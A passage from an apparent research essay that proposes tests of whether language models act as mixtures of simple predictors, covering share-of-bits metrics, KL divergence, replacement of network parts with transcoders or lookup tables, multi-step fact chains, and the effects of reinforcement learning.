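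Researchers would fix both predictors in advance and run them on the same new documents. They would also report the size of the mixing rule, because a large enough rule can reproduce any model. Supporters of the mixture claim should expect the share to stay near 100% as language models improve, while critics should expect it to fall. For example, if a better model reached 3 bits and the mixture stayed at 5.5, the share would drop to 64%.

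A weak baseline inflates any mixture's score. If the baseline gave equal probability to 50,000 tokens, or 15.6 bits per token, the mixture in the example would score 83% instead of 69%. The same happens with real compressors. Measured from a baseline of 8 bits per byte, which treats all 256 byte values as equally likely, cmix 11 achieves 98% of nncp's saving on the Wikipedia gigabyte. Yet nncp gives an average 100-byte sentence thousands of times the probability that cmix 11 gives it.

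The share also does not measure whether the two predictors agree. Suppose a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, while the mixture gives them 1/8 and 1/2. Both need 4 bits to encode the pair, so the share is 100%, although they disagree about both tokens. Even if we treat all the other tokens as a single alternative, the KL divergence from the model to the mixture averages 0.53 bits per token. A study should therefore report the divergence next to the share. Researchers can estimate it by having the model generate text and measuring how many more bits per token the mixture needs than the model. Two predictors might also agree closely because both predict the language well, so the comparison should include tokens that the model gets wrong.

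The more serious problem is that the small remaining difference in loss may account for most of what a model can do. Suppose the mixture matches the model on all but five tokens of a 200-token worked solution, and those five are the results of calculations. The model gives each of them a probability of 0.9, and the mixture gives each 0.01. The mixture's loss is then 6.5 bits higher on each of the five tokens, which averages to 0.16 bits per token over the whole solution. With the unigram and model losses from the first example, the mixture's share would be 97.5%. But the model would get all five results right 59% of the time, and the mixture about once in ten billion attempts.

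Breaking the share down by context length and type of token would help. Scheibner and colleagues found that three of their four models had almost the same loss after 1,000 characters of context but differed considerably within the first 100. Two models can therefore look equally good on long texts even if one is worse at using short contexts, and the share for the whole text would hide this difference. For worked solutions, researchers should report the loss on the results separately from the loss on the surrounding words.

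### Replacing parts of the network

The internal version of the claim needs a test inside the network. Researchers would replace an attention head or a feed-forward network with an explicit predictor, such as a table of bigram counts or an exact-match rule, and leave the rest of the network alone. The result is usually a fraction of the loss recovered:

recovered = (loss with the part removed − loss with the replacement) / (loss with the part removed − original loss).

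If removing a part raises the loss from 3.5 to 4.5 bits, and the replacement brings it down to 3.7, then the replacement recovers 80% of the increase. Researchers would replace more and more parts until only the mixture remained. They would also limit the total size of the replacements and the rule that combines them, perhaps to a thousandth of the original parameter count, and show how the result changes with the limit.

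If the internal version is correct, simple replacements should recover nearly all the loss, even when many are used together. If later layers build on intermediate results, as in Claude's step from Dallas to Texas to Austin, replacements should work well in early layers but much less well in later ones.

Current interpretability work shows how difficult full replacement is, even without the limit on size. Attribution graphs rely on a substitute for a model's feed-forward networks, which in *Circuit Tracing* is a cross-layer transcoder. On a single prompt, the substitute model can match the original exactly because researchers add back the transcoder's errors. When the transcoder fully replaces the networks without these corrections, the two models have the same most likely next token for only about 50% of prompts from the Pile, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

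*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a much higher figure, with the replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model agreeing with the original on 98.7% of tokens. That test used only 50 prompts for each stage of a memory task, so the replacement might do much worse on ordinary text. Neither percentage measures log loss, and neither replacement consists of simple predictors. The percentages give a rough indication of how accurately today's methods can rebuild a network from parts that people can inspect.

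*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) warns against judging a replacement by how accurately it copies each layer's output. A small error in one layer may greatly affect the next, so the paper also compares the whole model's predictions, using KL divergence and agreement on the top token.

It also matters what the replaced layers receive as input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes three procedures:

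| Procedure | Input to each replaced layer |
|---|---|
| Clean-input | What the original network would have supplied |
| Error-propagating | What the earlier replacements produced, including their errors |
| Single-layer | The original network's values, with only one layer replaced at a time |

A perfect replacement would give similar results under all three procedures. The error-propagating procedure matters most for the mixture claim, because with clean inputs the original network could compute "Texas" and pass it to a simple table of state capitals. The table would then appear to answer the question by itself.

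The recovered fraction can mislead in much the same way as the share of bits. If removing all the feed-forward networks raised the loss from 3.5 to 12 bits per token and the replacements reduced it to 5, the recovered fraction would be 82%, but the model would still be 1.5 bits per token worse than before. Researchers also shouldn't retrain the rest of the network after inserting a replacement, because the remaining parts might learn to do the missing work. But a failure without retraining is ambiguous too, because the simple predictor might carry the right information in a form that later layers can't use.

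### Chains of steps that the corpus does not contain

The fourth test uses text in which familiar steps form a new chain. In one such passage, Ada's key is in the blue tin, the blue tin is in Ben's car, and Ben's car is at the harbour. A second key is in a red tin, which is in Cal's car, which is at the station. The model must complete "Ada's key is now at the" without writing any intermediate steps.

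A match model can find the place where the passage mentioned Ada's key, but that leads only to the blue tin. Counts from the passage don't favour "harbour" over "station", since each has followed "car is at the" once. A mixture limited to matching and blending would therefore give the two words about the same probability, while a model that follows the chain would strongly favour "harbour". Researchers could then swap the two tins and change nothing else, and the model that follows the chain should switch to "station".

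The passages should vary in the order of the facts, the names and the number of steps. With four equally likely places, guessing gives a log loss of 2 bits. The loss of a mixture of context counts should stay near 2 bits for every chain of two or more steps. If the network composes steps, its loss should be much lower for short chains and rise when the chain needs more steps than its layers can carry out.

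Researchers can also test chains of facts from the training data. They would need a model with a public training corpus, and they could use an index like infini-gram's to check that the corpus doesn't contain the combined fact. An exact search can miss paraphrases and translations, so the model might still have memorized a correct answer. Using invented facts in the prompt mostly avoids this problem.

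A correct answer would rule out plain context counting. To test sharing between similar contexts as well, supporters of the mixture claim would have to choose a small similarity measure before anyone saw the passages. A wrong answer is ambiguous when the facts come from training, because the error may come from where the network stored them, as in Zhang and Chen's experiments.

Shalizi recommends a related 2024 test by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, which uses an artificial world whose structure is known. A model that has learned the structure should treat histories as equivalent if they lead to the same state and distinguish them if they don't. In the example of Ada's key, one story might move the key straight to the harbour, while another takes it through two other places first. The model should make the same predictions about its location after either story. Checking many continuations would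 catch a model that gets one question right by a shortcut.

### From 12 billion parameters to open conjectures

The studies that fitted simple statistics to language models' outputs used models with at most 12 billion parameters, and the fits in the 2025 study were already getting worse as the models got larger. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* reports that in October 2026 its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A good fit to Pythia's predictions for the last word of a sentence is poor evidence about how models capable of such a proof work.

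However, the proof doesn't refute the mixture claim by itself, because a system can solve a hard problem through many easy predictions. For example, a simple lookup can't add two 50-digit numbers in one step, because no practical table could hold every possible sum. But if the system writes out one column at a time along with the carry, each column needs only a table of 200 entries, for two digits and a carry of 0 or 1. Matching would have to find the right digits, and the table would then give the sum's digit for that column and the next carry. Each token the system writes becomes part of the context for the next one, so simple predictions can form a long computation.

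Shalizi points out that if a predictor gets the next symbol's probabilities exactly right, and can update its internal state using only the old state and the newest symbol, then its predictions are right arbitrarily far ahead. In practice the probabilities are never exact, and small errors matter in a long argument. If each token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining a proof, a 10,000-token proof succeeds about once in 22,000 attempts, unless later steps correct the mistakes.

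Reinforcement learning rewards a model for whole answers that succeed, instead of scoring each token against existing text. The trained model may therefore assign high probability to steps that are rare in its original corpus, so counts from that corpus would describe its predictions badly. This poor fit alone would not show that the model had stopped behaving like a mixture. A fair comparison would also let the mixture count the successful solutions from reinforcement learning and adjust its weights using the same rewards.

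To separate these effects, researchers could test the same model before and after reinforcement learning, once with an immediate answer and once after written reasoning. With invented figures for the share of problems solved:

| Model | Immediate answer | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5% | 30% |
| After reinforcement learning | 10% | 80% |

In this example, reinforcement learning barely improves immediate answers, so most of its benefit comes from better use of written steps. Whether the mixture claim holds would then depend mainly on how the model chooses each step. The result would be much less favourable to the claim if accuracy on immediate answers to new multi-step problems rose to 80%, because the model would have to solve each problem within a single prediction.

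Researchers could also compare the mixture with the model token by token on a finished solution. The mixture would probably do well on grammar, notation and repeated expressions. The comparison matters most at tokens that introduce a new idea, such as an auxiliary function that makes a proof possible. If the mixture gives such a token nearly as high a probability as the model, written reasoning may explain much of the model's ability. If the mixture's loss is 20 bits higher than the model's on that token and almost the same elsewhere, the mixture doesn't explain the important step, even if its average loss is very low.

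Outside researchers can't run most of these tests on the strongest systems, because they don't have the parameters or the training text and often can't see the full probabilities. They can still run the chain test with invented facts if they can turn off written reasoning. The companies that build these systems could run all four tests, starting with whether the share of bits is lower in their largest model than in a 12-billion-parameter model trained on the same text.
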